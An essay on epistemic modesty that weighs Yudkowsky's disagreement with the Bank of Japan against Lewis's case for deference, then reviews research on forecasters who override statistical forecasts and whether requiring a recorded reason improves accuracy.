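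In an example from Elga, the listener knows something the expert doesn't. A man has secretly seeded the clouds for rain, and his trusted forecaster, unaware of this, puts the chance of rain at 5%. He should believe what she would believe if she knew about the seeding, rather than adopt her 5% or ignore it. To work that out, he has to know that her estimate doesn't account for the seeding. The forecaster at 30% has the same problem with her panel at 3%. If her number rests on a document the panel has never seen, she should add that evidence to what the panel already knows. She has much less to add if the panel has read the document and thought little of it.

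The listener needs to know what each forecast is based on and where it started. A forecaster can often explain this in a sentence, without making a persuasive argument. "I relied on the March survey" might not convince anyone, but a listener who had already counted that survey would know not to count it again.

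## Yudkowsky and the Bank of Japan: trusting a personal model over an institution

Unlike van Inwagen, who disagreed with a fellow professional, Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed with a central bank, though his field is AI and decision theory. He decided that the Bank of Japan was making a mistake that cost the country trillions of dollars, and he used this as the first example in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), his book about when people can expect to do better than the institutions around them. By the standards of Gregory Lewis's defence of epistemic modesty, published at about the same time, Yudkowsky should have had far less confidence in his own view.

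### A footnote about Japan

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Inadequacy and Modesty*, the book's first chapter, tells how a friend challenged him over a footnote in a paper he was writing. The paper needed a growth rate for a fully developed economy, and he refused to use Japan's because he thought its central bank was creating far too little money. The friend, whom he calls John, asked how he could claim to know this. John could think of other reasons for Japan's slump, such as an ageing population, few women in paid work and heavy regulation. He had also seen Yudkowsky make confident contrarian claims that turned out to be badly wrong, for example about the causes of obesity.

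The theory behind the footnote is fairly standard. If a central bank lets total spending stagnate, firms take in less money but wages are slow to adjust, so firms hire less and the economy produces less than it could. Creating more money raises spending, and some of the extra spending pays for goods and services that nobody would otherwise have produced.

Yudkowsky got this view from economists' blogs, above all Scott Sumner's. He trusted these writers because he had seen their earlier predictions come true and because their reasoning made sense to him, as far as he could follow it. While writing the chapter, he found that Nobel laureates had criticised the Bank too, and that earlier Japanese governments had hinted that it should create more money. Ben Bernanke, who later chaired the US Federal Reserve, had written about the Bank's mistakes. So Yudkowsky was siding with some experts against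 others, and John's question was partly about how an amateur could know which ones to trust.

### How well a system pays for correct answers

Before deciding whether he could know better than an institution, Yudkowsky asks how strongly it rewards people for being right and whether someone who spots an error can correct it.

Yudkowsky thinks the best estimates our civilisation produces are the short-term prices of heavily traded shares relative to one another. Investment firms hire people with physics doctorates, pay them for beating the market, and find out quickly whether they have. A trader who discovers a systematic error of 1% could make a billion dollars, and her trades would push the price towards the right value. Thousands of people can try this without anyone's permission. He therefore defers to these prices completely, and says that neither he nor his readers can predict a 5% move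 in Microsoft's shares over the next two months.

Yudkowsky illustrates the idea with an old joke about an economist who won't pick up a $20 bill in the street, reasoning that someone would already have taken a real one. The economist is wrong on a quiet street, and five of the twenty young people Yudkowsky asked had found a $20 bill at some time. But a bill that has been lying for hours on the floor of Grand Central Station is probably fake or glued down.

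A single committee runs the Bank of Japan, and its governors earn no bonus when the economy grows. Only the Bank controls the money supply, so an outsider who sees a mistake in its policy can't fix it. She also can't profit by betting against Japanese shares, because other investors have seen the mistake too and prices already reflect it. *Notes on Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), a reader's summary of Yudkowsky's book, describes such systems as inadequate but inexploitable, and gives schools as another example. The summary adds that the governors had a reason to do nothing, since they would be personally responsible if a new policy failed.

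This shows that a mistake at the Bank could last, but not that the Bank was making one. Yudkowsky agrees, and says he would not have been surprised to find the governors competent, or much surprised to find them incompetent. The argument about incentives only gives a prior probability of error, so the conclusion that the Bank was wrong has to rest on its critics' case.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader finds the case against an institution decisive 80% of the time when the institution is wrong and 16% of the time when it is right. Finding a case decisive then multiplies the odds that the institution is wrong by five. For a share price with a 1% chance of being badly wrong, this raises the probability to about 5%. For a central bank with a 30% chance of following a badly mistaken policy, it raises the probability to 68%. Because the starting probabilities differ so much, the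 same reader can reasonably reject an argument against the market and accept an equally persuasive one against the Bank.

But the result also depends on how well she judges arguments. Arthur, in the earlier example, recognised 90% of good arguments but also mistook 60% of bad ones for good ones. An argument he finds persuasive therefore multiplies the odds by only 1.5, which raises the 30% to 39%. Yudkowsky doesn't estimate how often central banks go badly wrong or how often he misjudges economic arguments, and his confidence depends on both.

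Yudkowsky places medicine somewhere below the stock market. His wife had severe seasonal affective disorder, a depression that returns every winter. An hour a day in front of a small lightbox had not helped her, but sunlight in Chile had. Yudkowsky found no published study of much brighter indoor light, so he spent about $600 and hung 130 LED bulbs in their home. Her symptoms mostly disappeared in the first winter and partly in the second, when she spent most of her time under fewer lights. One commenter on *Inadequacy and Modesty* had doubted that medicine could miss something so obvious, then came across an article in which researchers at the US drug regulator reported that failure to find the right dose was a major reason for rejecting new drugs.

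A result from one patient with no comparison group is weak evidence, and Yudkowsky says he would be moderately surprised if the treatment worked reliably for others. But he didn't need to know better than doctors to buy the bulbs. If a winter without depression was worth $6,000 to the couple, a 10% chance of success was enough to justify the cost. Even Lewis accepts that people often know best what helped their own back pain, and becomes sceptical only when they generalise from it. Monetary policy is different because no individual can run an inexpensive test of it.

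### Why Yudkowsky rejects a duty of modesty

Yudkowsky uses "modesty" for a family of views that people who think they can do unusually well are probably deluding themselves. The software developer Hal Finney, for example, proposed a demanding form of the justification norm, in which we follow the majority by default and depart from it only for "good and convincing reasons". He added that it is not enough that our own opinion seems sound to us.

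Research on self-assessment gives modesty some support by showing that feeling competent is only weak evidence of being competent. In the original study of the Dunning–Kruger effect, people who scored in the lower half thought, on average, that they had done better than about 60% of test-takers, while people in the upper half thought they had done better than about 70%.

Yudkowsky replies that he based his case against the Bank on the governors' incentives, the critics' past predictions and the economics, not on feeling competent or on the mere fact that the Bank disagreed with him. He also thinks that general self-doubt is useless for deciding where one might do better, because it applies equally to a central bank and the stock market. Someone who wants to do anything unusual has to tell the two apart, and he thinks they should do so by studying incentives.

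This is a fair complaint against people who respond to every disagreement by asking "who am I to judge?". It is weaker against a careful modest forecaster, who would also defer more to some institutions than to others. A commenter on the chapter pointed out that modesty doesn't require the agonised self-doubt Yudkowsky describes, since a forecaster can adjust their probabilities and move on.

### What Japan's economy did next

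The Bank's policy changed less than a month after the exchange with John. Andolfatto (2016), in *The failure to inflate Japan*, writes that the government and the Bank announced a 2% inflation target in January 2013, and that in April the Bank announced a plan to reach it by buying very large amounts of securities, mainly government bonds, with newly created money. The new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, hoped to reach the target in about two years.

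Yudkowsky took the outcome as confirmation. He writes that Japan's real (inflation-adjusted) GDP had been trending downward and then immediately grew by 2.3%. He concludes that the economy had been running that far below its capacity for lack of money.

In *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, Matthew Barnett (2023) compared this with official figures. Real GDP had not been falling before 2013, except during the global financial crisis. It grew by about 2.0% that year, but Barnett could see no clear change in the trend after Kuroda took over. There was also no substantial, sustained inflation until 2022. Prices jumped in April 2014, but almost certainly because of a sales tax increase.

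Barnett doesn't think the Bank was wrong to create more money, and he doesn't strongly disagree with Sumner's general views. Sumner responded that the policy did raise real GDP, but that "trillions of dollars" seemed excessive. He noted that share prices rose as if investors expected faster growth, and that unemployment fell well below its level in the mid-2000s boom. Growth in the working-age population was also slowing sharply, so steady GDP growth could conceal a benefit. He thought Barnett had shown only that Yudkowsky might be wrong.

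The Bank's own assessments changed over time. Two years into the programme, the Bank of Japan's *Quantitative and Qualitative Monetary Easing* (2015) reported that it had lowered real interest rates by slightly less than one percentage point and was mostly working as intended. But according to Jiji Press' *BOJ Bulldozes Massive Easing despite Little Yield in Late 2015* (2026), based on minutes released ten years later, the board had made little progress towards its inflation target by October 2015 and postponed the date for reaching it, partly because energy prices had fallen.

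In December 2024 the Bank published a longer review. Kihara (2024), in *BOJ bids final farewell to Kuroda's radical policy experiment*, called the review a rare criticism of the Bank's past policies because the Bank admitted in it that the stimulus had changed public expectations less than planned. Kihara reports that research for the review found the stimulus had raised the level of GDP by 1.3% to 1.8% on average. A related study, described in Bloomberg's *Japan Stimulus Staved Off Years of Deflation, BOJ Study Says* (2024), attributed up to 0.7 percentage points of inflation to the stimulus.

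For an economy of about $5 trillion, 1.3% to 1.8% is $65 billion to $90 billion a year, or roughly $0.7 trillion to $1 trillion over eleven years. That total falls short of trillions, so the estimate doesn't support Yudkowsky's figure. It doesn't refute the figure either, because a bolder programme might have achieved more and a full account of the Bank's mistakes would include losses from before 2013.

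The estimate could also be too high, since Bloomberg notes that the Bank's studies generally favour its past conduct. Arab News' *Economists see BOJ’s policy review as insufficient* (2024) reports complaints that the review neglected the stimulus's side effects. Ohta, an academic, compared the 2013 programme with the easing under Kuroda's predecessor and found that the earlier policy had a greater effect on markets and the real economy. If Ohta is right, 2013 was not the turning point that Yudkowsky describes.

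John's alternative explanations, which included demographics and women's employment, also look better in hindsight. Kuroda's successor, Ueda (2024), says in the speech *Achievement of the 2 Percent Price Stability Target and Japan's Economy* that the easing stimulated the economy and helped to end deflation, but he also blames Japan's long slump on a falling population, cheap imports and the habit of expecting prices to stay flat. Inflation then stayed below 2% partly because women and older people took jobs in large numbers, which held wages down.

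Yudkowsky was probably right that the Bank of Japan should have created more money, but he overstated how much this would achieve and misread the evidence that he thought had proved him right. A defender could say that his remedy was never properly tested because the Bank never did enough to produce 2% inflation, but then what happened in 2013 can't count as a successful test either.

Yudkowsky admits that governments will tend to try only the most mainstream of his ideas, so the ideas that get tried are a biased sample. A commenter on the chapter gives an example. Suppose someone proposes fifty policies, the government adopts ten, and eight of those succeed. That looks like an 80% success rate, but thirty of the forty policies the government didn't adopt may have been ones that any expert could see were foolish.

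### Adam, Beatrice and the ideal observer

Lewis begins with two equally good judges, Adam and Beatrice, who disagree about whether a tree is an oak. They have shared all their reasons, but Adam still thinks it 80% likely and Beatrice 40%. Oliver knows nothing about the tree, only that they are equally good judges. He has no reason to favour either, so he should say 60%. Lewis argues that Adam and Beatrice should say 60% too, because they also know that they are equally good judges, and the right probability can't depend on which of them is making the estimate.

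Because 60% is the average of the two original forecasts, its Brier score can't be worse than their average score. It also beats a partial compromise in which Adam says 70% and Beatrice says 50%, each leaning towards their own view. Their average Brier score is then 0.17 if the tree is an oak and 0.37 if it isn't, compared with 0.16 and 0.36 if both had said 60%. Adam will sometimes do better by leaning towards his own view, but he can't tell when.

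Lewis argues that Adam can set aside what he knows about the leaves without wasting it, because he already used this knowledge to reach 80%. If he averages his 80% with Beatrice's 40% and then adjusts the result because of the leaves, he counts the same evidence twice.

Lewis admits in a footnote that simple averaging can fail when people can infer each other's evidence from the probabilities they state, as Bob did from Ann's. Adam and Beatrice have nothing left to infer, because they have shared all their reasons.

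The case for averaging gets stronger with more people of equal ability, for the same reason that scientists take repeated readings from a bad thermometer. Lewis recommends deferring to experts rather than averaging with them. He compares the amateur to a sundial and the expert to an atomic clock, because someone who can read the clock learns nothing more about the time from the sundial.

Lewis has an idealised consensus in mind. He imagines perfect reasoners who all agree about some question. Overnight they lose some of their abilities, pick up various biases, and forget what they used to believe. In the morning they disagree, and they try to work out what they believed the day before. If they are equally impaired and their opinions are scattered evenly, the middle is a good guess. But if those who kept more of their abilities give higher probabilities, the group should raise its estimate,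 perhaps above anyone's current opinion. If some of them share a bias, the group should correct for it. Lewis's modest forecaster therefore looks for such patterns instead of just copying the average of a survey.

Carl Shulman, who had discussed the essay with Lewis, challenged him to apply his method to hard cases, suspecting that he would either reach absurd probabilities or quietly abandon it. Lewis gives about a 10% probability to the existence of God. He discounts the many ordinary believers because they did not form their beliefs independently, and the philosophers of religion because religious people are more likely to enter that field. The result doesn't seem absurd, but it depends heavily on Lewis's own judgement about whose opinions to discount and by how much. He also gives about 10% to libertarian free will, which is van Inwagen's position, and one in 100,000 to a genuine case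 of cold fusion.

### Whether experts often fail, and whether outsiders can tell where

Much of the dispute depends on how often whole groups of experts get things wrong and whether outsiders can reliably tell which groups, two factual questions that Lewis takes up towards the end of the essay. To do better than the experts, an outsider needs them to fail often enough and needs to be able to tell when they have. If experts often fail but she can't tell their failures from their successes, she still does best by deferring.

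On the first question, Lewis agrees that expertise is sometimes missing where one would expect it. For example, public health experts know a lot about smoking but often much less about nicotine. Still, he thinks that even bad incentives seldom lead people away from the truth. A drug company wants studies that favour its product, and those are easier to get if the drug works.

This is a strong reply to the argument from the governors' pay. A governor earns the same whether Japan grows or stagnates, and he knows far more about Japanese banking than Yudkowsky does. Fear of blame for a failed experiment is a better explanation, because it would push the Bank towards doing too little. But economics bloggers don't get a bonus when Japan's economy grows either, and they may attract more readers by being provocative than by being right. Incentives alone gave Yudkowsky no reason to trust Sumner over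 the Bank. He also needed the bloggers' past predictions, which he mentions but doesn't list.

Lewis is sceptical of people with a reputation for being right when the experts are wrong. He compares them to venture capitalists because their bold guesses are right more often than chance, but still wrong more often than not. If a typical contrarian claim is right 5% of the time and one person's claims are right 20% of the time, her claims deserve investigation, but anyone who simply believes them will be wrong four times out of five. He says these people don't seem to limit their dissent to subjects where there is a good explanation for why experts would fail, and that some successful contrarians may just be lucky.

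He gives no count of contrarian claims and their outcomes, so this is an impression, much like Yudkowsky's view of central banks. He also relies on an impression to answer the complaint that modesty makes people slow to accept new truths, including moral ones such as the wrongness of slavery. He says that modesty also protects people from waves of mistaken enthusiasm, and that these seem to be more common.

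The Japanese case gives some support to both Yudkowsky and Lewis. The Bank of Japan probably did follow a poor policy for years, as Yudkowsky says respected institutions can. Yudkowsky, an intelligent outsider, picked a credible critic of the bank to trust, but then got the trend in real GDP wrong, exaggerated the stakes and thought events had proved him right. His errors support Lewis's doubts about outsiders, although a single case can't settle either point.

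Lewis's own method might not have led him to trust the Bank. His rule of thumb is to find the relevant experts, believe what they agree on, and have little confidence in anything when they disagree. If the relevant experts were macroeconomists in general and not just the Bank's board, a modest reader in 2012 might have thought the Bank was probably too cautious, without being sure. Sumner, the economist whom Yudkowsky trusted, is closer to this modest view than Yudkowsky is. In a passage Lewis quotes, Sumner says he should argue for his own economic models but carry out the consensus policy if he became dictator. Seen from far enough away, he writes, "there is no objective reason to favor my view over Krugman's."

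### Choosing whom to defer to

The most practical objection to modesty is that someone has to choose the experts. Lewis and Habryka (2018) discussed this at a conference on effective altruism. For example, most people say God exists, most philosophers say he doesn't, and most American philosophers of religion say he does. Lewis conceded that people can adjust their choice of experts until they get the answer they want. Habryka suggested that general skill at reasoning may matter more than knowledge of a subject. If a superforecaster spent a week studying whether cold fusion is possible, he might trust her over the average physicist. Lewis thought most subjects require more detailed knowledge than that.

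Sometimes the relevant field isn't obvious. In the early 1940s, experts on explosives would have said that a bomb vastly more powerful than any existing one was impossible, while the physicists building it would have said it was possible. Lewis suggests looking at whether people change their minds when the two groups talk, and in which direction. One could also look at what third parties concluded after hearing from both groups, such as the American and German governments.

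These methods are sensible, but using them takes judgement, and Lewis admits that doing so begins to look like an inside view. He still thinks they are usually more accurate, for the effort involved, than studying the physics oneself. That seems right for someone who has only an afternoon to spend on the question, but less so for someone who can study it for a year.

Another problem for Lewis, as for the equal weight view, is that few experts on disagreement accept his position. He replies that they may be asking whether people are entitled to hold firm rather than whether holding firm makes them more accurate. He also proposes being modest about everything except modesty itself, which he concedes is inelegant.

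*Epistemic modesty*, a blog post partly inspired by Yudkowsky's book, discusses a related worry. Like Weatherson's baseball fan, someone who corrects for possible flaws in her reasoning seems to have to keep correcting until she believes almost nothing. Making each correction tiny doesn't help, because meeting an equal who disagrees can require her to go from 80% to 50%. Where she has a track record, though, one correction may be enough. If events she gave an 80% chance have happened 70% of the time, she can say 70% and stop, since the record already reflects all her flaws. The problem remains for questions that leave no record.

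Another objection concerns what counts as a reason to trust a peer less. Suppose a patient considers two doctors equally good judges of whether a sleeping pill works. One of them then defends his answer with homeopathy, the belief that extremely diluted substances can cure disease. Under strict modesty, it seems the patient may not trust him less for this, because she may not judge who is a peer on a question by her own view of the arguments about it. Yet she could have trusted him less if he had made the same argument about headaches, and it is hard to see why his bad reasoning should count when it is about headaches but not when it is about the pill.

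A defender of modesty can reply that this exception again lets a novice dismiss every expert. For example, someone who thinks imports make a country poorer may find every trade economist's reasoning bad. But this person's mistake is reasoning badly about trade, and a better rule might be to demote a peer only for errors one can recognise without assuming the answer to the disputed question. The patient can do this, because scientists rejected homeopathy long before anyone asked her about the sleeping pill. Yudkowsky could not easily do it with the Bank, because his judgment that the governors were reasoning badly about money depended on assuming that Sumner's reasoning was sound.

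### Reasons that cost nothing to give

Lewis discusses several reasons people give for rejecting an expert consensus. People who are wrong can offer most of these reasons as easily as people who are right.

| Reason for rejecting the experts | Why it is cheap | What would strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Months of careful study | Experts have studied for years and still disagree | A better record of predictions in the field |
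| A simple argument that refutes them | They probably know it already | A good answer to their reply |
| Bias among the experts | Amateurs may share it | Evidence that it outweighs what the experts know |
| New evidence | Experts may know of it and think it weak | Experts who change their minds on seeing it |
| Hostility to outsiders | Most cranks say this | Agreement from insiders with nothing to gain |

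The second row describes a common experience, in which a student learns in an introductory economics course that the minimum wage must destroy jobs because firms will dismiss anyone whose work is worth less than the minimum. Lewis points to a poll of 38 American economists who were about evenly divided on whether raising it would reduce employment among low-skilled workers. They all know the introductory argument, so they presumably know something else too.

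According to Hanson's argument about priors, every dissenter is claiming to be more reliable than the people she disagrees with, and a better reason has to support that claim. A reason that dissenters give about equally often whether they are right or wrong provides almost no support. Suppose that 5% of dissenters on some subject are right. If 95% of those who are right accuse the experts of bias, and 90% of those who are wrong do too, hearing the accusation raises the chance that a dissenter is right from 5% to about 5.3%. Now suppose that 60% of the dissenters who are right have made a successful public prediction on the subject, compared with 15% of those who are wrong. Learning that a dissenter has made one raises her chance of being right from 5% to about 17%, so she is still probably wrong but much more worth listening to.

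By this standard, Yudkowsky's remark about the governors' pay carries little weight, since critics could say the same of almost any public body. His reliance on bloggers with good records carries more weight, though readers would need to see the records.

Lewis credits Pablo Stafforini with a way to test a dissenter's case without waiting for events. The dissenter and a sceptic hire an expert to read the argument. If she changes her mind, the sceptic pays her fee; otherwise the dissenter does. For a dispute like the one over Japan, a commenter on *Inadequacy and Modesty* suggested conditional prediction markets, in which people bet in advance on what GDP or inflation will be if the central bank adopts a policy and if it doesn't. If Yudkowsky and John had written down such forecasts before April 2013, Barnett could have checked them ten years later without guessing what either man would have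 counted as success.

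## Business forecasters who had to record a reason

Companies that sell thousands of products face a small version of Yudkowsky's problem every month. Software forecasts each product's sales, and managers can override forecasts they think are wrong. Actual sales are known within weeks, so researchers can measure whether managers forecast better when they have to give a reason.

The software usually extrapolates from past sales. A common method, exponential smoothing, averages past sales, giving the most weight to recent months, and some versions allow for trends and seasons. The manager may know something that past sales don't show, such as a supermarket's plan to halve the price of a ketchup next month. *Forecasting* (2020), a large review of the field, reports that changing a statistical forecast by hand is the most common form of judgmental forecasting in practice. Goodwin and Fildes (2022),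 in *Forecasting with Judgment*, find that companies' forecasts still often rely heavily on judgment, despite machine learning.

### When managers overrule the software

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, collected 66,068 forecasts and the actual sales from three manufacturers and a retailer. Managers changed 63% of the forecasts at a pharmaceutical company, 92% at a food company and 61% at a maker of household products. The retailer's staff changed only 8% in one product group and 14% in another. They had over 26,000 forecasts to make each week, so they probably lacked the time to change more.

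The table gives the error as a percentage of actual sales, before and after the managers' changes. The means exclude the most extreme 2% of cases.

| | Mean error: software | Mean error: after change | Median error: software | Median error: after change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, forecast raised | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, forecast lowered | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
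| Retailer, forecast raised | 32.1% | 64.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
| Retailer, forecast lowered | 40.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

Lowering a forecast improved accuracy by every measure. Raising one reduced the median error at the manufacturers, but some increases were so excessive that the mean error went up. About a third of the manufacturers' increases were in the wrong direction, because sales turned out lower than the software had predicted. The researchers checked whether managers had merely expected a real rise too early, but they found little sign of this and blame optimism instead.

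The retailer's results look worse than they were. Its staff used the word "forecast" both for the most likely level of sales and for the amount of stock that would cover all but the most extreme demand. Fildes and Goodwin (2007) explain in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* that the staff were often estimating the second number, which is deliberately higher.

The manufacturers' 7,405 changes improved the forecasts by an average of 3.6 percentage points. If the managers had not raised any forecasts, the average improvement would have been about 9.3 points.

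Larger changes were also more likely to be in the right direction. When the manufacturers' managers raised a forecast by more than the typical amount, they had the direction right 74% of the time, compared with 55% for smaller increases. For reductions the figures were 79% and 63%. In the published version of the study, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) add that small changes often made forecasts less accurate. Fildes and Goodwin think people make a large change only when they have good information, because senior managers may notice if it goes badly wrong. If so, these companies already had an informal norm that people should be able to justify their changes, but it applied only to large departures from the software's forecast.

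Managers give sensible reasons for changing forecasts. Armstrong and Collopy (1998), in *Integration of Statistical Methods and Judgment for Time Series Forecasting*, cite a survey of forecasters at 96 American corporations, in which the main reasons were knowledge of the business environment (39%), knowledge of the product (30%) and past experience (26%). But people can find a reason for almost anything. Fildes and Goodwin describe managers who explained a jump in sales by saying that customers were stocking up before a price increase. The explanation for customers not stocking up before the previous year's increase was high interest rates and uncertainty. Fildes and Goodwin also repeat a story that a financial news channel, on the day in 2003 when news broke of Saddam Hussein's capture, used it to explain a rise in the price of US government bonds and, half an hour later, a fall.

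If reasons are this easy to find, requiring one might seem pointless.

### Goodwin's experiment

Goodwin (2000) tested three ways of getting people to make better use of statistical forecasts. The first made the software's number the default, so people had to ask explicitly to change it. The second required them to record a reason for each change. The third had them enter the size of the change, such as "plus 40", instead of a new forecast, such as "540". The explicit request and the recorded reason both helped people use the software's forecasts better and forecast more accurately. Entering the size of the change was less successful.

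According to *Golden Rule of Forecasting* (Armstrong and colleagues, 2015), the 48 participants reviewed statistical forecasts of sales one period ahead. Without special instructions, they changed 85% of the forecasts and had a median error of 10%. When they had to justify each change by picking a reason from a list, they changed 35% and had a median error of 3.6%.

These effects are large, but the review is not entirely reliable about their size. It says the revised forecasts were 2.8% less accurate than the software's in both cases, which is impossible if the two errors were 10% and 3.6% and the software's forecasts were equally good in both. Perhaps 2.8% was the software's median error. If so, participants who had to give reasons nearly matched the software but would still have done slightly better by leaving its forecasts unchanged. The review also misreports the four-company study, giving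 the food company's rate of changes as the rate for all 60,000 forecasts.

According to the summary of the experiment in *Restrictiveness and guidance in support systems* (Goodwin, Fildes and colleagues, 2011), requiring reasons made unnecessary changes significantly less frequent without making people less inclined to make beneficial ones. This matters for the justification norm because a rule that discouraged all changes equally would have reduced changes made on a whim, but would also have kept what people knew about coming promotions out of the forecasts.

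### Why writing down a reason might help

Some algebra shows why unnecessary changes do harm. Let *e* be the amount by which sales will exceed the software's forecast, and *a* the amount the manager adds. Her change turns a squared error of *e*² into (*e* − *a*)². On average, this alters the squared error by:

**average of *a*² − 2 × average of *a* × *e***

Suppose the software is right on average and the manager reacts to a random fluctuation in last month's sales. Her change is then unrelated to *e*, so the second term is zero and she raises the mean squared error by the average of *a*². If the software's mean squared error is 400 (a typical miss of 20 units), random changes of 10 units raise it to 500.

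Now suppose she knows of a promotion that will add 50 units. The software's mean squared error for that month is 2,500 + 400 = 2,900. Adding 30 units to the forecast reduces the error to 800, and adding the full 50 reduces it to 400. Adding 100 brings it back to 2,900, and adding more than that makes her forecast worse than the software's.

A reason requirement may help people tell these situations apart. "Our biggest customer is running a promotion in May" is easy to write down, while someone who only feels that the line on the graph looks low may struggle to write a reason and leave the forecast alone. Other research suggests that changing a forecast helps when people have information the software lacks. Armstrong and colleagues cite a review in which changes improved accuracy in six of eight studies where people knew the business, but in only one of seven where they didn't.

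But the people in the experiment who only had to request a change also forecast better, although they gave no reason. Goodwin and colleagues say that even having to answer the question "Do you wish to make an adjustment?" reduced unnecessary changes. Some of the benefit may therefore come simply from an extra step that makes people pause, which would make the result weaker evidence for the justification norm than it first appears.

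In their own experiment, however, Goodwin and colleagues tested two obstacles that did not improve accuracy. Participants played forecasters at a company that supplies supermarkets and made 41 monthly forecasts, nine of them for months with a promotion. A message board told them about promotions and about colleagues' hunches, which sometimes contradicted each other. For one group, the software blocked any change below a certain size. A second group was advised to make changes only in promotion months, and a third was free to do anything. The ban reduced unnecessary changes, but it also discouraged useful ones and led people to make others too large. Participants often ignored the advice and found it less acceptable than the ban.

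The ban failed because it was based on the size of a change. Having to give a reason makes the forecaster consider the basis for the change, which is closer to what determines whether it will help. Still, the experiment had no group that had to give reasons, so it doesn't compare the two rules directly.

The kind of reason people have to give also matters. Armstrong and colleagues describe experiments from 1980 in which Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked people general knowledge questions and how likely their answers were to be right. Writing one reason against their answer reduced people's errors by 4%, but writing a reason in favour had only a small effect. Sales forecasters who justify a change are giving reasons in favour of it. If this helps them, it is probably because they drop changes they can't justify, not because they judge the remaining ones more accurately.

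Showing forecasters their results seems to discourage changes less than requiring them to record a reason. Armstrong and colleagues report that managers in 21 countries changed 99.7% of 8,411 sales forecasts for medicines. After feedback on the harm these changes were doing, they changed 98.4%.

Companies that think they record forecasters' reasons may not do so effectively. In Fildes and Goodwin's survey of 149 forecasters, 69% claimed that their firms recorded reasons, but none of the four companies the researchers observed did so effectively. The recorded reason may also not be the real one. Armstrong and Collopy mention a survey of 45 managers at a large conglomerate, 64% of whom thought that forecasts were frequently politically motivated. A manager who raises a forecast to please the sales director can still write "promotion". The record still has some use, because someone can later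 check how sales turned out whenever the manager gave that reason. Fildes and Goodwin recommend such reviews after large errors, as long as they don't become a search for someone to blame.

Some researchers now give this job to AI under similar rules. In *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026), a language model may revise a statistical forecast only through a restricted set of actions backed by evidence. *JudgeCast* (2026) describes another automated system, which sometimes failed even when it had good reasons for a revision. It changed forecasts that were already nearly right or moved them in the wrong direction. Similar earlier periods generally supported these changes, and nothing available at the time showed that the current period was different.

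### When explaining makes judgement worse

In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler reported that people can make worse judgements when they are asked for their reasons. Students tasted five strawberry jams that trained tasters for *Consumer Reports* had ranked from best to nearly worst. Students who only rated the jams agreed fairly well with the experts, with an average correlation of 0.55. Among those who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, the correlation was 0.11. In a second experiment, students who analysed their reasons before choosing courses were less likely to take the ones that former students had rated highly.

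Wilson and Schooler think that people who have to explain a preference pick features that are easy to put into words, such as how chunky a jam is, and then adjust their preference to fit. The features that determined their original reaction may be harder to name. The result casts doubt on the assumption that stating reasons brings people closer to expert opinion, although it is debatable whether a student who disagrees with Consumer Reports about jam is making a mistake.

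This is less of a problem for Goodwin's rule, because participants who accepted the software's forecast didn't have to explain anything. The jam tasters all had to explain themselves, including those who would otherwise have agreed with the experts. This is a reason to require justification only from people who depart from the aggregate, since asking everyone for reasons might create unfounded dissent. But Goodwin's rule would still disadvantage a manager whose hunches are reliable, because she would have to keep quiet or invent a reason and risk coming to believe it.

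Research on accountability, meaning the expectation of having to justify oneself to others, also gives mixed results. In their review *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that people think more self-critically when they know before forming an opinion that they will have to explain it to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. People who know what the audience thinks tend to move towards its view, and people who have already committed themselves look for ways to defend what they did. Both problems can affect a manager who changes a forecast and then fills in a form for a sales director who wants higher numbers.

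Lerner and Tetlock also concluded that people generally judge better when they expect others to assess how they reached a decision than when only the result will count. In one of the experiments behind this view, Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw found that people who had backed a disappointing product put less additional money into it if they expected to have to justify how they decided. Goodwin's rule is a mild form of this process accountability.

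A later forecasting tournament suggests the opposite. In *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty* (2017), Welton Chang, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues, including Tetlock, randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability for ten months. Those accountable for their accuracy did better than those accountable for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. However, forecasters accountable for their reasoning shared knowledge more effectively, which helped others become more accurate.

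The tournament lasted long enough for people to learn from their results, which may explain why its findings differ from those of the shorter experiments. Sales forecasters also get results every month, so their companies could score them on accuracy as well as ask for reasons.

### When to trust a hunch

Some experts have reliable intuitions that they can't explain. Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of intuition, and Gary Klein, who studied skilled professionals such as fire commanders, expected to disagree about how common this is, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they found that they mostly agreed. They trust an expert's intuition if the environment contains regular patterns and the expert has had a good chance to learn them through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. They don't accept confidence as a substitute, since people can feel just as sure when these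 conditions are missing.

One example comes from intensive care for newborn babies, where experienced nurses could sometimes tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. At first they couldn't say how they knew. When researchers questioned them closely about particular cases, the nurses identified the signs, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. Their judgements were good before anyone could explain them, so babies would have died under a rule that ignored unexplained judgements. But it was still worth looking for the explanation, because other nurses could then learn the signs.

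The mountain guide may meet both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions if she often finds out whether slopes she distrusted were dangerous. A sales manager gets feedback every month, but many of the movements she tries to predict are random, so over years of practice she may learn patterns that don't exist. This is a good reason to ask her for more than a hunch. The conditions are hardest to meet for someone predicting an event that has never happened, because she has had no cases to practise on.

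### Overruling a panel instead of software

Goodwin's participants were overruling a statistical forecast that was good enough to be worth protecting, but defaults are not always this good. In the four-company study, repeating the retailer's last weekly sales figure would have been more accurate on average than using its software's forecasts. Under a strict reason requirement, a manager who sensed that the software was performing badly but couldn't say why would have had to accept its forecasts. Anyone can discover this kind of problem by comparing past forecasts with sales, but that check isn't possible for a panel that gives a 3% chance of an unprecedented event in the next ten years.

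Results are also needed to check whether requiring a reason stops the right people. Goodwin could see that the requirement led sales forecasters to make fewer harmful changes while still making useful ones. If people who dissent from a panel had to give a reason, the requirement might silence those with poor hunches, or it might silence those with good hunches and leave the people who are best at inventing arguments.

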